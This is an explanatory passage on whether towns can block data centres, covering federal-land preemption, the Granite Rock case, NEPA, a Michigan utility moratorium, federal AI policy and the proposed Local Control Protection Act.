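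Local zoning generally doesn't bind the federal government on its own land, because the Constitution makes federal law supreme and gives Congress power over federal property. A private company that leases the land has less protection. In *California Coastal Commission v. Granite Rock* (1987), the US Supreme Court let California require a permit from a company mining in a national forest. The Court held that the state could impose environmental rules, but assumed that federal law displaced state land-use planning. A company with a data centre on federal land could therefore probably avoid the county's zoning but not the state's pollution limits.

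In July 2025, the Department of Energy chose four of its sites in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina for data centres, and then invited proposals from companies.

A lease of federal land normally brings a project under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), so neighbours might get an environmental study and a comment period, unless the agency used a categorical exclusion. Their county board would have no vote on the project.

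A town may still have some influence if the site needs its water or sewers. In April 2026 a utilities authority near Ypsilanti, Michigan, paused new water and sewer service to data centres for a year. The pause affects a project by the University of Michigan and Los Alamos National Laboratory, even though Michigan's public universities are largely exempt from local zoning.

### Federal proposals for and against local control

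The Trump administration's AI framework would leave zoning to the states. The Regulatory Review traces this position to a December 2025 executive order, which said that a proposed federal law overriding state AI laws should exempt those on data centres.

The Center for American Progress, a liberal research institute, has pointed out that the exemption is narrow. The same order directs agencies to identify funding they could withhold from states with "onerous AI laws", and that part has no exemption for data centres. An agency could in theory threaten a state's funding over a moratorium, though it would have to argue that a rule about buildings and electricity is an AI law. The framework is only a set of recommendations to Congress and doesn't take power away from towns.

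Representative Rob Bresnahan, a Republican from northeastern Pennsylvania, wants Congress to strengthen local refusals. He introduced the Local Control Protection Act, H.R. 9262, on 11 June 2026, arguing that small towns must either accept projects their residents oppose or drain their budgets in court. Ripon Advance's *Bresnahan’s Local Control Protection Act addresses data center development* (2026) describes its main provisions:

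- Developers could not sue a local government in federal court for refusing a data centre, if the refusal rested on documented findings or on concerns such as health, water or community character.
- Federal agencies could not approve permits for a data centre while its developer was challenging a local zoning refusal in any court.
- A developer that wanted federal incentives would need an enforceable community benefits agreement, open to the public.

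The ban on federal lawsuits would not stop most challenges to zoning refusals, because developers usually bring them in state courts, as Related Digital did in Saline Township. It might not apply in Trenton either, because Prologis is defending an approval it already has. The rule on federal permits would also apply to state lawsuits, but it would affect only developers that need a federal permit. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both houses pass it first.
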